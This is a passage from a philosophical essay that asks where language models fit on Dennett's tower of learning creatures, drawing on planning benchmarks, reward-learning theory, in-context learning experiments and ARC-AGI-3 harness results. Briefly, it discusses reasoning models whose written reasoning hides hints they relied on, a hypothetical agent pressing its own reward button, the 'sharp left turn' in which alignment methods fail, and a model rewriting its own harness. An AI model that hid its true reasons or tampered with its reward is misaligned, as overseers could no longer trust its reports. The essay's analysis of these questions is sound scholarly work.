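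Renaming the moves is a useful check because it shouldn't affect a solver that simulates each move by the stated rules, but should make one that guesses from familiar puzzles do much worse. The large drop suggests that much of o1-preview's success came from familiarity. It does not prove that the model tested nothing, since people also find a puzzle harder when its terms are nonsense.

More recent models do better. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared three of them with LAMA, a conventional program that plans by searching through sequences of actions. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary problems as LAMA did. Renaming still lowered all three models' scores, but by less than earlier studies had found. Companies have since released considerably stronger models, so these results are best read as a minimum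 for current models.

Even a perfect score would not settle whether a language model is Popperian. The language model might have tried out several plans in some inner model and rejected the bad ones, or it might have produced the right plan straight away. LAMA's search is visible in its code, but a benchmark records only the language model's answer.

Written reasoning provides better evidence because it shows some of the process. Models that reason in writing often propose an approach, follow it until it fails, and then try another. Although writing is arguably an action, nothing in the outside world responds to what the model writes until it gives its answer or calls a tool, so it can reject options along the way without trying them in the world.

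Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, deliberately separated generating from testing. In one of their tasks, the model must make 24 from four numbers, using each once and only ordinary arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a possible first step is 4 + 9 = 13, but this leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. Another is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. A program outside the model had GPT-4 propose steps, had it judge separately whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, and kept only the most promising steps. GPT-4 solved 74% of the problems this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single chain of reasoning.

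This meets the strict standard because the system generates several candidates, estimates where each one leads, and chooses based on those estimates. But the harness discarded the weaker candidates, so the agent as a whole meets the standard, not the model alone. GPT-4 proposed and judged the candidates, but it almost always failed when it had to write a single chain of reasoning.

In other systems the tester is a separate component. Millière and Buckner describe SayCan, a robot that chooses among skills it already has. A language model scores how relevant each skill is to a person's instruction, another learned component estimates the chance that the skill would succeed at that moment, and the system multiplies the two. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and, to use invented numbers, the language model scores "wipe the table" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If the robot isn't holding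 a sponge, the other component might estimate the chances of success at 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first, whereas the language model's scores alone would have sent it to wipe the table.

Newer reasoning models propose and reject options in their own text, without an outside program to prune them. It remains unclear whether the written rejection determines the model's choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A model's written reasoning may therefore differ from how it reached its choice.

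This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn a model's reasons from what it writes, but it is less serious here. In a long calculation, the model needs the intermediate results it has written down, and if it abandons an approach because the numbers don't work, its next attempt usually starts from that failure. Some of this written work very likely affects the answer. A reasoning model therefore probably passes the strict test at least some of the time, while a model that answers at once has shown only good first guesses and, in the case of the rhyme, an ending chosen in advance.

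A small robot with a consequence engine passes the same test more clearly than any language model does, though it can do almost nothing else. The tower's floors evidently don't measure general ability.

### Tool user or tool?

Gregorian creatures think with tools that others have designed. The lenient test is whether a system uses such tools at all, and a language model passes because it uses words. It can also call other tools when a harness provides them, and Millière and Buckner note that access to a code interpreter considerably improves models' results on hard mathematics problems. The strict test, which the Copybots failed, requires an inner model in which the creature uses its tools, so the case for calling a language model strictly Gregorian is no better than the case for calling it strictly Popperian.

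Dennett denied that speakers must understand what words are before they can use them. He thought children first use words competently and then come to understand them gradually through practice. He therefore could not have relied much on the common objection that language models do not understand the words they use. But practice does not change a deployed model's weights as it changes a child, so any understanding that depends on those weights must have been acquired in training.

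Dennett's public warnings late in life were about something else. Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023) quotes his complaint in The Atlantic that AI allows anybody to make "counterfeit people", which he called the most dangerous artifacts in human history. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (2024), he dismissed the idea of a conscious AI enslaving humanity with a "Yawn!" and said that he feared the loss of human trust. These remarks concern what people will take the systems for, and a good counterfeit could stand on any floor or none. (The interview also likens language models to his theory that streams of content compete for influence in the brain, but the comparison is the interviewer's.)

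He also said in that interview that a baby who grew up without other people or language would have a consciousness hugely different from ours. On Dennett's tower, such a child would have the lower floors and hardly any of the top one. A language model is close to the opposite case, because it has an enormous share of what culture provides and little of what the child would have.

The word "artifacts" also fits the view that language models don't belong on the tower. *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use information that other people have gathered. The tower sorts kinds of creatures, and on this view a language model, like a library, isn't a creature.

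Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argued that language models are very good at passing on what people know and poor at finding out anything new. In one of their tests, participants had to choose an object to help them draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which is more closely associated with compasses, and a teapot, which would work because it has a round base. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did so less reliably.

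Something used as a tool can also use tools. Before electronic machines, observatories employed people called computers to do long calculations with printed tables. Astronomers used these people much as they later used machines, but the people were still thinking with the tables. So the comparison with a library has to rest on some other difference between models and people. One possible difference is that a model has no purposes of its own for its tools to serve. Millière and Buckner point out that even an agent that sets its own subgoals is ultimately following a prompt that a person wrote.

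Recent mathematical results give more reason to doubt the claim that models only transmit existing knowledge. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that results without such proofs could contain errors. But if even a few of the checked theorems are new and of any interest, the model has done more than pass on what people had already proved.

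Novelty alone would not show this, because the Copybots' figure of eight was also new and came only from copying errors. A proof differs because most random changes ruin it, so something must separate the good attempts from the bad. The model, the harness or Lean could do this, and a finished proof does not show which one did. If Lean filtered out most of the bad attempts, the case resembles SayCan, where the language model proposes actions and another component tests them.

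A creature can be Gregorian without discovering anything itself. The one that read "left lever gives food" was Gregorian because it could use what someone else had found out. So if Gopnik and her colleagues are right that models are poor at discovery, this counts mainly against placing them on the Popperian floor.

The verdicts below are for a deployed model without a harness.

| Floor | Strict test | Verdict | Lenient test | Verdict |
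|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Selection in a reproducing population shaped its behavior | Fails | Designers chose it from many designs and then left it fixed | Passes |
| Skinnerian | The results of its actions lastingly change its dispositions | Fails | The results change what it does later in the same session | Passes in part |
| Popperian | It works out where several options lead, and this decides its choice | Probably passes when it reasons in writing; not shown when it answers at once | Experience or current information filters the options it produces | Passes |
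| Gregorian | It tests options in an inner model with tools that others designed | Same as for the strict Popperian test | It uses words or other tools that people designed | Passes |

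## Are the lower rungs to be found in training?

A deployed model fails the strict Skinnerian test because the results of its actions don't change its weights, although they did during reinforcement learning. Someone who wants to keep the ladder could therefore count a system's whole history. On this proposal, the network passed through the lower rungs before deployment, first by learning regularities in pretraining and then by learning from the results of its own attempts. People who observe only the deployed model see the result of this learning but not the process.

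Whether this works depends on what happened to the network in training, and on whether a capacity that operated during training still counts as the network's own.

### Training on two levers

Researchers call the part of a system that assigns probabilities to actions its policy. A very small policy could consist of two scores, one for each lever, and turn them into a probability with this formula, where e is about 2.718:

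chance of pressing left = e^(left score) / (e^(left score) + e^(right score))

Both scores start at 0, so the chance of pressing left is 0.50. After each press, a separate training program adjusts the scores by a policy-gradient rule. Developers use more elaborate versions of this rule to train language models with reward. The simplest version makes two changes:

- to the score of the lever pressed, add step size × reward × (1 − that lever's chance)
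- from the score of the other lever, subtract step size × reward × that lever's chance

Suppose the policy presses left and gets food, and the reward and step size are both 1. The left score rises to +0.5 and the right score falls to −0.5, so the chance of pressing left becomes 0.73. A second rewarded press on the left would raise it to 0.82.

Suppose the developers freeze the scores when the chance of pressing left is 0.73, and someone then rewires the levers so that only the right one gives food. The policy's average reward per press would fall from 0.73 to 0.27 and would still be 0.27 after a thousand presses. Longer training before the freeze would have made this worse, since a policy frozen at 0.82 would earn only 0.18. If the training program were still running, a single rewarded press on the right would cut the chance of pressing left to 0.39.

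In deployment, the frozen preference looks like an instinct, because the policy keeps pressing left after the rewiring, as Dennett's Darwinian creature does. We would need the training record to tell whether the preference came from the policy's own rewarded presses or from the survival of its ancestors, because no test on the frozen policy alone could show this.

The policy's two scores also differ from the numbers that the Skinnerian creature kept. Those numbers moved towards 1 because food counted as 1, so they were estimates of what a press would bring. The policy's scores are only preferences, so a score of +0.5 doesn't stand for half a meal, and nothing in the frozen policy refers to food.

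### Selecting and correcting

The old distinction between selective and instructive processes helps match the stages of training with processes in animals. A selective process generates variants and keeps those that turn out well. An instructive process gets the correction directly from the environment, so it doesn't have to hit on the right answer first. Dennett argued in 1975 that generating and testing lies behind every adaptive improvement. Godfrey-Smith agrees that selection comes first overall, but he thinks the first mechanism natural selection produced for adapting during an animal's life was associative learning, which is instructive.

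Reinforcement learning is selective in this sense, since the network has to produce an attempt before anything can score it. Psychologists have long described reward learning in animals this way. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) divided it into principles of variation, which explain why an animal produces a behavior before any reinforcement, and principles of reinforcement, which explain how some of that behavior is then eliminated. *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Evolutionary Biology* (Donahoe, 2012) likewise treats reinforcement and natural selection as parallel processes, in which simple steps build complex results over time.

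Pretraining works differently, although the arithmetic can be identical. Suppose the two scores belong to the words "left" and "right", both start at 0, and the next word in the training text is "left". With a step size of 1, the usual rule for reducing prediction error moves the scores to +0.5 and −0.5, as the rewarded press did. But the network didn't have to produce "left" to get this correction, because the text supplied the answer.

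The difference matters most when the network hardly ever gives the correct answer. Suppose "right" is correct, but the network gives it only a 1% chance. One step of pretraining raises that chance to nearly 7%. A policy that gives the right lever a 1% chance would need about 100 presses, on average, to try that lever once, and the rule above would change nothing until it did.

Pretraining therefore has more in common with learning associations than with trial and error. The network learns which words tend to follow which, without any reward, as Pavlov's dogs learned what followed the bell. Godfrey-Smith adds that many animals track whether one event predicts another, not just whether the two occur close together, and reducing prediction error pushes a network to do the same. A conditioned animal, though, already has a useful response, such as freezing, and learns when to make it, whereas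 a network starts with no such response and produces only predictions.

Godfrey-Smith's version of the tower puts learning by association before learning by reward, and a language model goes through the two in that order. But the model learns its associations from human writing, which belongs at the top of the tower and was not available to animals.

In Staddon and Simmelhag's terms, pretraining supplies the variation and reward selects from it. A model that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about a 1 in 10^47 chance of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never be rewarded for a correct one. A pretrained model already produces sensible attempts, some of which succeed. So in practice its learning from reward depends on earlier learning from culture, which reverses the order in Dennett's tower.

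### Evolution or a lifetime?

People have compared training to two biological processes. One is evolution, to which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, has compared pretraining. On this analogy, the deployed model is a newborn with rich instincts. The other is learning within a lifetime, which makes the deployed model an adult. The choice affects the proposal, because a model shaped by something like evolution would be merely Darwinian, while one shaped by something like lifetime learning would have been Skinnerian when it was young.

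Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, defends the lifetime analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become much more capable and the methods that kept them aligned with human intentions stop working. Some people support the prediction by pointing to humans, whose abilities grew rapidly in a short evolutionary time.

Pope answers that evolution had an unusual structure, in which each animal learned throughout its life and nearly everything it had learned disappeared when it died. Evolution then took one small step by changing how common various genes were. He estimates that a human brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, for each step evolution takes. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, some of this learning began to accumulate. He calculates that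 even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Developers put most of the computation for training an AI system into one large network and keep what it learns, whereas evolution ran through billions of learners and discarded what each had learned. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total on tuning GPT-4's design as it did on the final training run.

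*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far in concluding that forecasts of AI should not refer to evolution at all, because a full explanation of one development in human history doesn't make every other comparison with evolution worthless. This is a fair objection about forecasting, but it doesn't undermine Pope's description of the two processes, which is the part that matters for the ladder.

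His account of how learning happens does support the lifetime analogy. In both pretraining and reinforcement learning, a single network changes in many small steps and keeps the changes.

But Pope also says that humans learn all their lives, from reward and from prediction errors, and so were never trained in one environment and then deployed in another. He therefore treats ancient and modern humans as separate training runs. If so, a deployed model isn't much like an adult human, because its learning has stopped. In this respect its weights resemble a genome, which stays the same while the animal acts and can be shared by many individuals.

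The copies also start out with everything the original learned, whereas an animal's genome normally doesn't pass on what the animal learned. Godfrey-Smith cites a possible exception, with the caveat that the finding has to hold up: a 2014 report by Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler that mice passed a learned fear of an odor to their children and grandchildren through sperm. A deployed model is therefore best described as having learned much as an individual does and then been copied like an inheritance, and neither analogy covers both steps.

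### Whose learning was it?

If a rat learned to press a lever and then received a drug that permanently blocked further learning, it would keep pressing, just as the frozen policy keeps doing what it learned in training. Dennett's term "Skinnerian" doesn't distinguish between having learned from reward and still being able to. This does no harm with healthy animals, because an animal that has learned from reward can normally do so again.

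The rat at least did its own learning, since one nervous system chose its actions, registered the results and changed in response. In the lever example, the policy contains only the two scores. A training program contains the rule for changing them, another program may determine what counts as reward, and the developers decide when to stop. A language model's learning is divided in the same way.

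One could still say that the network learned, since it is what changed, and in reinforcement learning its own attempts determined how. The case is weaker for pretraining, where the network didn't supply the attempts. But being changed by a process doesn't show that the network can carry out that process itself. If passing the strict Skinnerian test requires being able to change one's dispositions in response to results, the system that passes is the network together with the training program and whatever scores the attempts.

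*Agency from a causal perspective* calls adaptation the most important mark of goal-directed agents. When the levers are swapped, the network alone does not adapt, but the network with its training program does.

The company can also adapt. If users complain about a model, its developers can change the reward and train a new version. This larger system clearly learns from consequences, and continues to do so after each release. But it includes people who could learn from consequences before they joined the company, so we can infer very little about the model from the system's success.

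One reason not to separate the network too sharply from its training program is that developers can reattach the program whenever they like, and the frozen policy would then start to adapt to the rewired levers. The drugged rat, by contrast, has lost its ability for good. It seems reasonable to say that the network can take part in learning by trial and error but can't do it alone.

### Does the learning have to continue?

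The philosopher Fred Dretske thought a system is an agent only if its own learning has shaped its behavior. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's conditions using a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet comes into view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. Pecking then brings tasty food, so the bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state, partly because the state tends to occur when red pellets are present. Dretske counted such pecking as an action governed by thought.

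A thermostat also has an internal state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating, but its designer made the connection. Dretske's own example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. The plant must register the season somehow, but it didn't learn to change color in response.

Dennett asked why learning should be needed, when evolution or design could set up the same connection. Butlin grants that the awkwardness of calling thermostats agents isn't enough to justify Dretske's requirement. Dung offers a reason to require learning in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. If a system's behavior is largely innate, its designer still controls much of it. Cats acquire behavior and preferences over their lives, and a highly autonomous system can likewise acquire ones its designer didn't intend. This reason is hard to apply to a deployed model.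 Its developers didn't write its dispositions by hand, but they chose the text and rewards that produced them, and they fixed the result before anyone used it.

Butlin's main objection to Dretske's conditions is that they are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, was trained by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Some of its internal patterns correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected those patterns to the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

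Butlin's remedy is to require learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce an output because of what the output makes possible later. Suppose a creature has to press a lever that opens a gate, which brings no food, and then walk through the gate, which brings food worth 1. In a common method called Q-learning, the creature keeps an estimate of each action's value and adjusts it in the direction of this error:

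error = reward + discount × value of the best next action − current value of this action

Once the creature has learned that walking through the open gate is worth 1, the error for pressing, with a discount of 0.9, is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the value of pressing goes up even though pressing itself has never brought food. AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

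Butlin's standard for agency differs from the Skinnerian one. A system that only learns which of several levers gives the most reward meets the Skinnerian standard, because it learns by trial and error. But it is generally not an agent on Butlin's account, because pressing a lever doesn't change the situation. Language models trained only to predict text aren't agents on his account either. Butlin allows that such a model might learn to choose words by looking ahead at what could follow, but he doesn't count this as agency if it serves only to predict the next word.

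His criteria suggest a different answer for a model trained with reward to write long solutions or use tools. Each token or tool call changes the model's next input, and the reward depends on the whole sequence.

Freezing the weights would not undo this. Butlin defines an agent as a system that performs actions, and counts an output as an action if the right kind of learning helped to cause it. He prefers this to the view that agents are systems with the capacity to learn, on which a frozen system would stop being an agent. On his account, a network becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one afterward. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that search forward with a model of their environment may even act for reasons.

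A drawback of this view is that two systems can behave identically even though only one is an agent. Developers can train a network to imitate a reinforcement learner by showing it the right action for each situation. Butlin says the imitator isn't an agent, because its own training took no account of what the actions led to. He also accepts that an exact replica of a living person that arose by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first. A deployed model is usually a copy too, but unlike the replica, it has its weights because of the original's training, so a defender of Butlin's view could reasonably count that training as part of the copy's history.

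*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) ties agency to a system's present ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The frozen two-score policy fails this test however it was trained, and a robot that simulates its next moves presumably passes even if it never learned from reward. Butlin objects that accounts based on what happens at the moment of acting struggle to separate AlexNet from DQN, which learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. Neither system reasons much before it responds, but DQN's outputs were selected for their consequences.

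Butlin's account describes what makes something an agent, not what it can currently learn, and that difference is important for the ladder. Even if he is right that a frozen system still acts, the system can't learn that the food has moved to the other lever.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against inferring from the training proposal that the network has a Skinnerian creature's interest in its rewards. He thinks reinforcement learning does not generally produce "reward optimizers", by which he means agents that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, or in his phrase "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

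In Turner's example, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the agent was computing at the time, such as how to recognize trash and pick it up. Later the agent works out that the button causes these changes. It could now press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened that behavior, so Turner expects it to keep collecting trash.

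Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that regularly comes with it. If an agent gets reward for reaching a goal that happens to be the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that mainly aim at it.

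His argument covers policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. The two levers are an extreme example, since the reward went into the update rule and never into the policy. He says he had not yet tried to analyze what happens when developers pretrain a language model and then apply reinforcement learning. This gap is sizable because a pretrained model may already contain much information about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning could strengthen computations about reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* also reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. Turner concedes that most people, offered pizza without pleasure or pleasure without pizza, would probably take the pleasure.

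Turner's view is compatible with Butlin's claim that systems trained by reinforcement learning have goals, which Butlin explains in terms of reward. By a goal, Butlin means a standard of success that comes from a system's history, and he says explicitly that he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind. If the agent ignored the button and picked up more trash, it could fall short of the standard that shaped it and still be doing what it was disposed to do.

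If Turner is right, training with reward gives the network habits but doesn't necessarily leave it with anything that still works as a reward. An animal moved to a new cage keeps its reinforcers, so it can still learn new behavior for food. The network, however, is normally deployed without the program that scored its attempts in training.

### Dependence without nesting

The proposal does preserve part of the dependence claim. A model that solves problems by writing out and rejecting options may well have needed reward to become good at it, but only during training.

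However, a model that had reward training may not have needed it. Butlin notes that models trained only to predict text write fluently and handle difficult language tasks, so using words doesn't depend on reward learning in the model itself. Reasoning in writing is more likely to depend on it, but developers can also train one model to imitate the written reasoning of another that did have reward training. The imitator then benefits from another system's trial and error, as the copiers in Rogers's model do, and may never have learned from reward itself.

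If other systems' learning counts as part of a system's history, it is hard to say where that history should end. The people who wrote the training text also learned from the results of what they did. So did the players whose games fill a printed manual of chess openings, but that doesn't put the manual on the Skinnerian floor. A defender of the ladder needs some limit, and the most natural one is to count only learning that changed the system's own dispositions. This limit includes reinforcement learning and excludes what the writers learned, but it also excludes whatever in the imitator's behavior comes from the other model's rewards.

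Placing the lower rungs in training means giving up the nested order within one individual at one time. The network took part in learning from reward during training, but the deployed model no longer does. Godfrey-Smith's account of nesting allows for lineages that have lost an early capacity. Deployment is a loss of this kind, except that someone chooses it for each model and can reverse it.

This makes the ladder much less useful for predicting what a system will do. If the nested order held for machines, anyone who saw a model plan well could infer that it also learns from its mistakes. If the lower rungs are found in training instead, they can infer at most that something learned from mistakes during training. They would still have to find out separately whether the deployed model will stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers a reward.

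## Can a deployed model still learn by trial and error?

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, but the results of an AI agent's actions can still change what it does next. Those results can stay in the context window for the rest of the session, or the agent can carry them into later sessions in its notes. Developers can also keep adjusting the weights while people use the system. An agent could learn to stop repeating an action that no longer works in any of these three ways, but only the third changes the weights, and how long the change lasts depends on the method.

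### Two levers in one session

Suppose an agent has pressed the left lever twice and got nothing, and the right lever once and got food. All three results are in its context window as text. One simple way to use them is to begin by treating every possible rate of success as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The estimate for each lever is then

estimated chance of food = (successes + 1) / (presses + 2)

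Before any presses, this gives 0.5 for both levers. After the three presses, it gives 0.25 (1/4) for the left lever and about 0.67 (2/3) for the right. A system that makes these estimates and presses the lever with the higher one will now press right. Its weights don't have to change, because they can supply the same procedure each time while the record of presses and results gets longer.

Besides good estimates, a learner needs to explore, which means sometimes pressing a lever that looks worse in order to find out more about it. Suppose the left lever gives a reward 60% of the time and the right one 90%, and the learner's first press is on the left and is rewarded. The estimates are now 0.67 for the left lever and 0.5 for the untried right one. A learner that always presses the lever with the higher estimate will stay on the left as long as that lever has given a reward more often than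 not. There is at least a one in three chance that it never tries the better lever.

Researchers call such problems bandits, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier attempts to solve them with pretrained language models, including one by Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024). The experimenters often had to add artificial help, and the models still did worse than standard algorithms. All of these models are now old, so the results don't establish a limit on what newer models can do.

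### Training a network to learn

Developers can train a network to use a record of its own results. For example, they could train it on thousands of boxes, each with two levers. One lever always gives food and the other never does, and which one gives food varies at random from box to box. The network gets ten presses on each box, and its input includes its earlier presses on that box and their results.

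A network that always presses the left lever gets an average of 5 pieces of food per box. A network that tries one lever and switches only if it gets no food averages 9.5. Reinforcement learning will therefore tend to strengthen whatever in the weights produces the second strategy. If the developers then freeze the weights, the network can still find the right lever on a new box by its second press. This is a case of meta-learning, in which slow learning that changes the weights produces a faster way of learning that doesn't change them.

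What the network learns depends on the boxes it trains on. If nobody rewired a box partway through, the network might have learned to switch after any failure, or to stay for good with whichever lever first gave food. Both rules score 9.5 in training. If the food then moves to the other lever, a network with the first rule switches after one failed press, while a network with the second keeps pressing the old lever.

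Laskin and colleagues named this kind of improvement in-context reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues report training a network on bandit problems and then giving it new ones in which the best choices were the opposite of those in training. With its weights fixed, the network still improved as its record grew, so it can't simply have memorized which choices were good.

Although nobody designed pretraining to work like the boxes, human writing contains many accounts of people trying something, failing and trying something else, and a network that predicts these accounts well may pick up how trial and error usually goes. Later reinforcement learning on long tasks resembles the boxes more closely, because a model that tries another command when one fails will be rewarded more often. These are reasons to expect some learning from reward in context, but experiments have to show whether it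 happens.

### Does the reward matter?

Song and colleagues argue that a deployed model does learn by trial and error. They gave a language model a task, scored its answer, and then gave it the same task again with all its earlier answers and scores in the context window. The score was just a number labeled "Reward", with no comment on what was wrong. In one version, they alternated between telling the model to give an answer unlike its earlier ones and telling it to use the high-scoring ones to give its best answer. The tasks included creative writing, competition mathematics, simulated science experiments, and making 24 from four numbers.

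The answers improved as the record grew, and got worse when the researchers kept the record short or left out the rewards. They call this a "duck test", meaning that something which behaves like reinforcement learning in so many ways probably is reinforcement learning. In two of the tasks, however, the model supplied its own rewards. Improvement there can't have come from outside feedback, so it is more like checking one's own work than finding out which lever gives a reward.

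Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the role of reward more directly by falsifying it. They had a model attempt the same programming problem up to 50 times, each time showing it up to ten of its earlier programs and the share of automatic tests each had passed. Depending on the run, they gave the true scores, reversed them so that the worst programs appeared to be the best, replaced them with random numbers, or left them out. They also ran a version with simulated science experiments, where each attempt took many steps.

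Seeing earlier attempts helped by nearly the same amount in all of these conditions. On the programming problems, models did slightly worse with reversed scores than with true ones, but still clearly better than with no record. The researchers then showed six models the same sets of programs and changed only the scores. The record helped in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, and true scores did better than both random and reversed ones in only 14 of those 147.

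To see what the models were using instead, the researchers measured how often one of them repeated a program it had been shown. Without a record, 16.3% of its answers matched one of the ten programs. This rose to 34.3% when the record showed the programs without scores. The lowest-scoring program appeared in 0.7% of answers without a record, 3.1% when the record showed programs without scores, and 2.5% when the record included its true low score. Showing the low score therefore reduced copying slightly, but the model was still more likely to repeat the failed program than if it had never seen it. If lever presses worked this way, a record of failed left presses could make an agent press left more often than it would with no record.

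I would be wrong, however, to treat a program as though it were a lever press.

A model can often judge a program by reading it, so the score may add little information, whereas only the results of pulling a lever show whether it gives a reward. The counting method also affects the results, because it treated a tie between true and false scores as indifference to reward. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models, none known to have more than 100 billion weights. Their results are good evidence that models can improve over repeated attempts without learning from reward, but weak evidence about what the largest models do when reward is the only clue.

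The form of the record made a large difference. When the researchers replaced the programs with a short written reflection on what had gone wrong, about 12% of answers matched an earlier program, fewer than with no record at all. Showing the model its failed programs seems to encourage copying in a way that describing the failure does not.

### Games without instructions

A harder test is to put a system somewhere unfamiliar and see whether it can find out what to do by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this kind built by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI benchmarks. It consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned on earlier ones.

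The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a fairly typical successful human finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. The foundation stops a run after five times the human number of actions. It accepted levels only if random play would solve them no more than once in 10,000 tries. A creature that could only repeat rewarded actions would therefore make almost no progress, because it gets no reward until it finishes a level. A good player has to learn from results that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as a block moving when it presses a key.

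The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. At its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

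Several later models have scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. The leaderboard includes results from both harnesses, so these scores shouldn't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7%.

Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few worked examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model that can infer a rule from examples it is given may still be unable to discover one by acting.

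Some of the progress may come from training on similar games. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their color code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. To prevent a repeat, the foundation keeps most of the new games private and makes these unlike the public ones. Even if companies did train a model on thousands of similar games, as the developers did with the boxes, the model would learn the general skill of exploring from training but would still have to find out the rules of each new game while playing it.

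### What the harness keeps

Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% must come from what the harness did with the model's inputs and outputs. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and compacts a long history so the model can keep using its earlier work.

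OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only its past moves and brief notes. Once that history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part was dropped too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

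Both sides have a point because they measure different things. A chess player who forgot her thoughts after every move but kept the list of moves could still play, but would have to work out her plan again each time. Her results would show how well she can reconstruct a plan, a real skill, but would understate how well she plays with an ordinary memory.

More thinking on each turn doesn't make up for the loss. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The improvement came mainly from having earlier work available.

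Everything the Provider Adapter carries forward came from either the game or the model, so the harness didn't discover the rules. But a harness can also contain strategies that people worked out, and then the score partly reflects their work. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built by hand. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that harness. The foundation concluded that such a harness helps with games like those its designers had in mind but not with others.

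With the Provider Adapter, the model finds out how the game works, and the harness determines whether that finding is still available on the next move. The learning belongs to the agent they form together. The network and its training program formed a similar pair, but the training program had to compute how to change the weights, while the harness only has to store what the model produced.

A harness can do more than store information. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists control of context and memory, tools, the organization of planning, and how often to call the model, and notes that the benchmark prescribes none of these choices. A model that rewrote its own harness could change how the agent learns as well as what it has learned.

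### Notes and new weights

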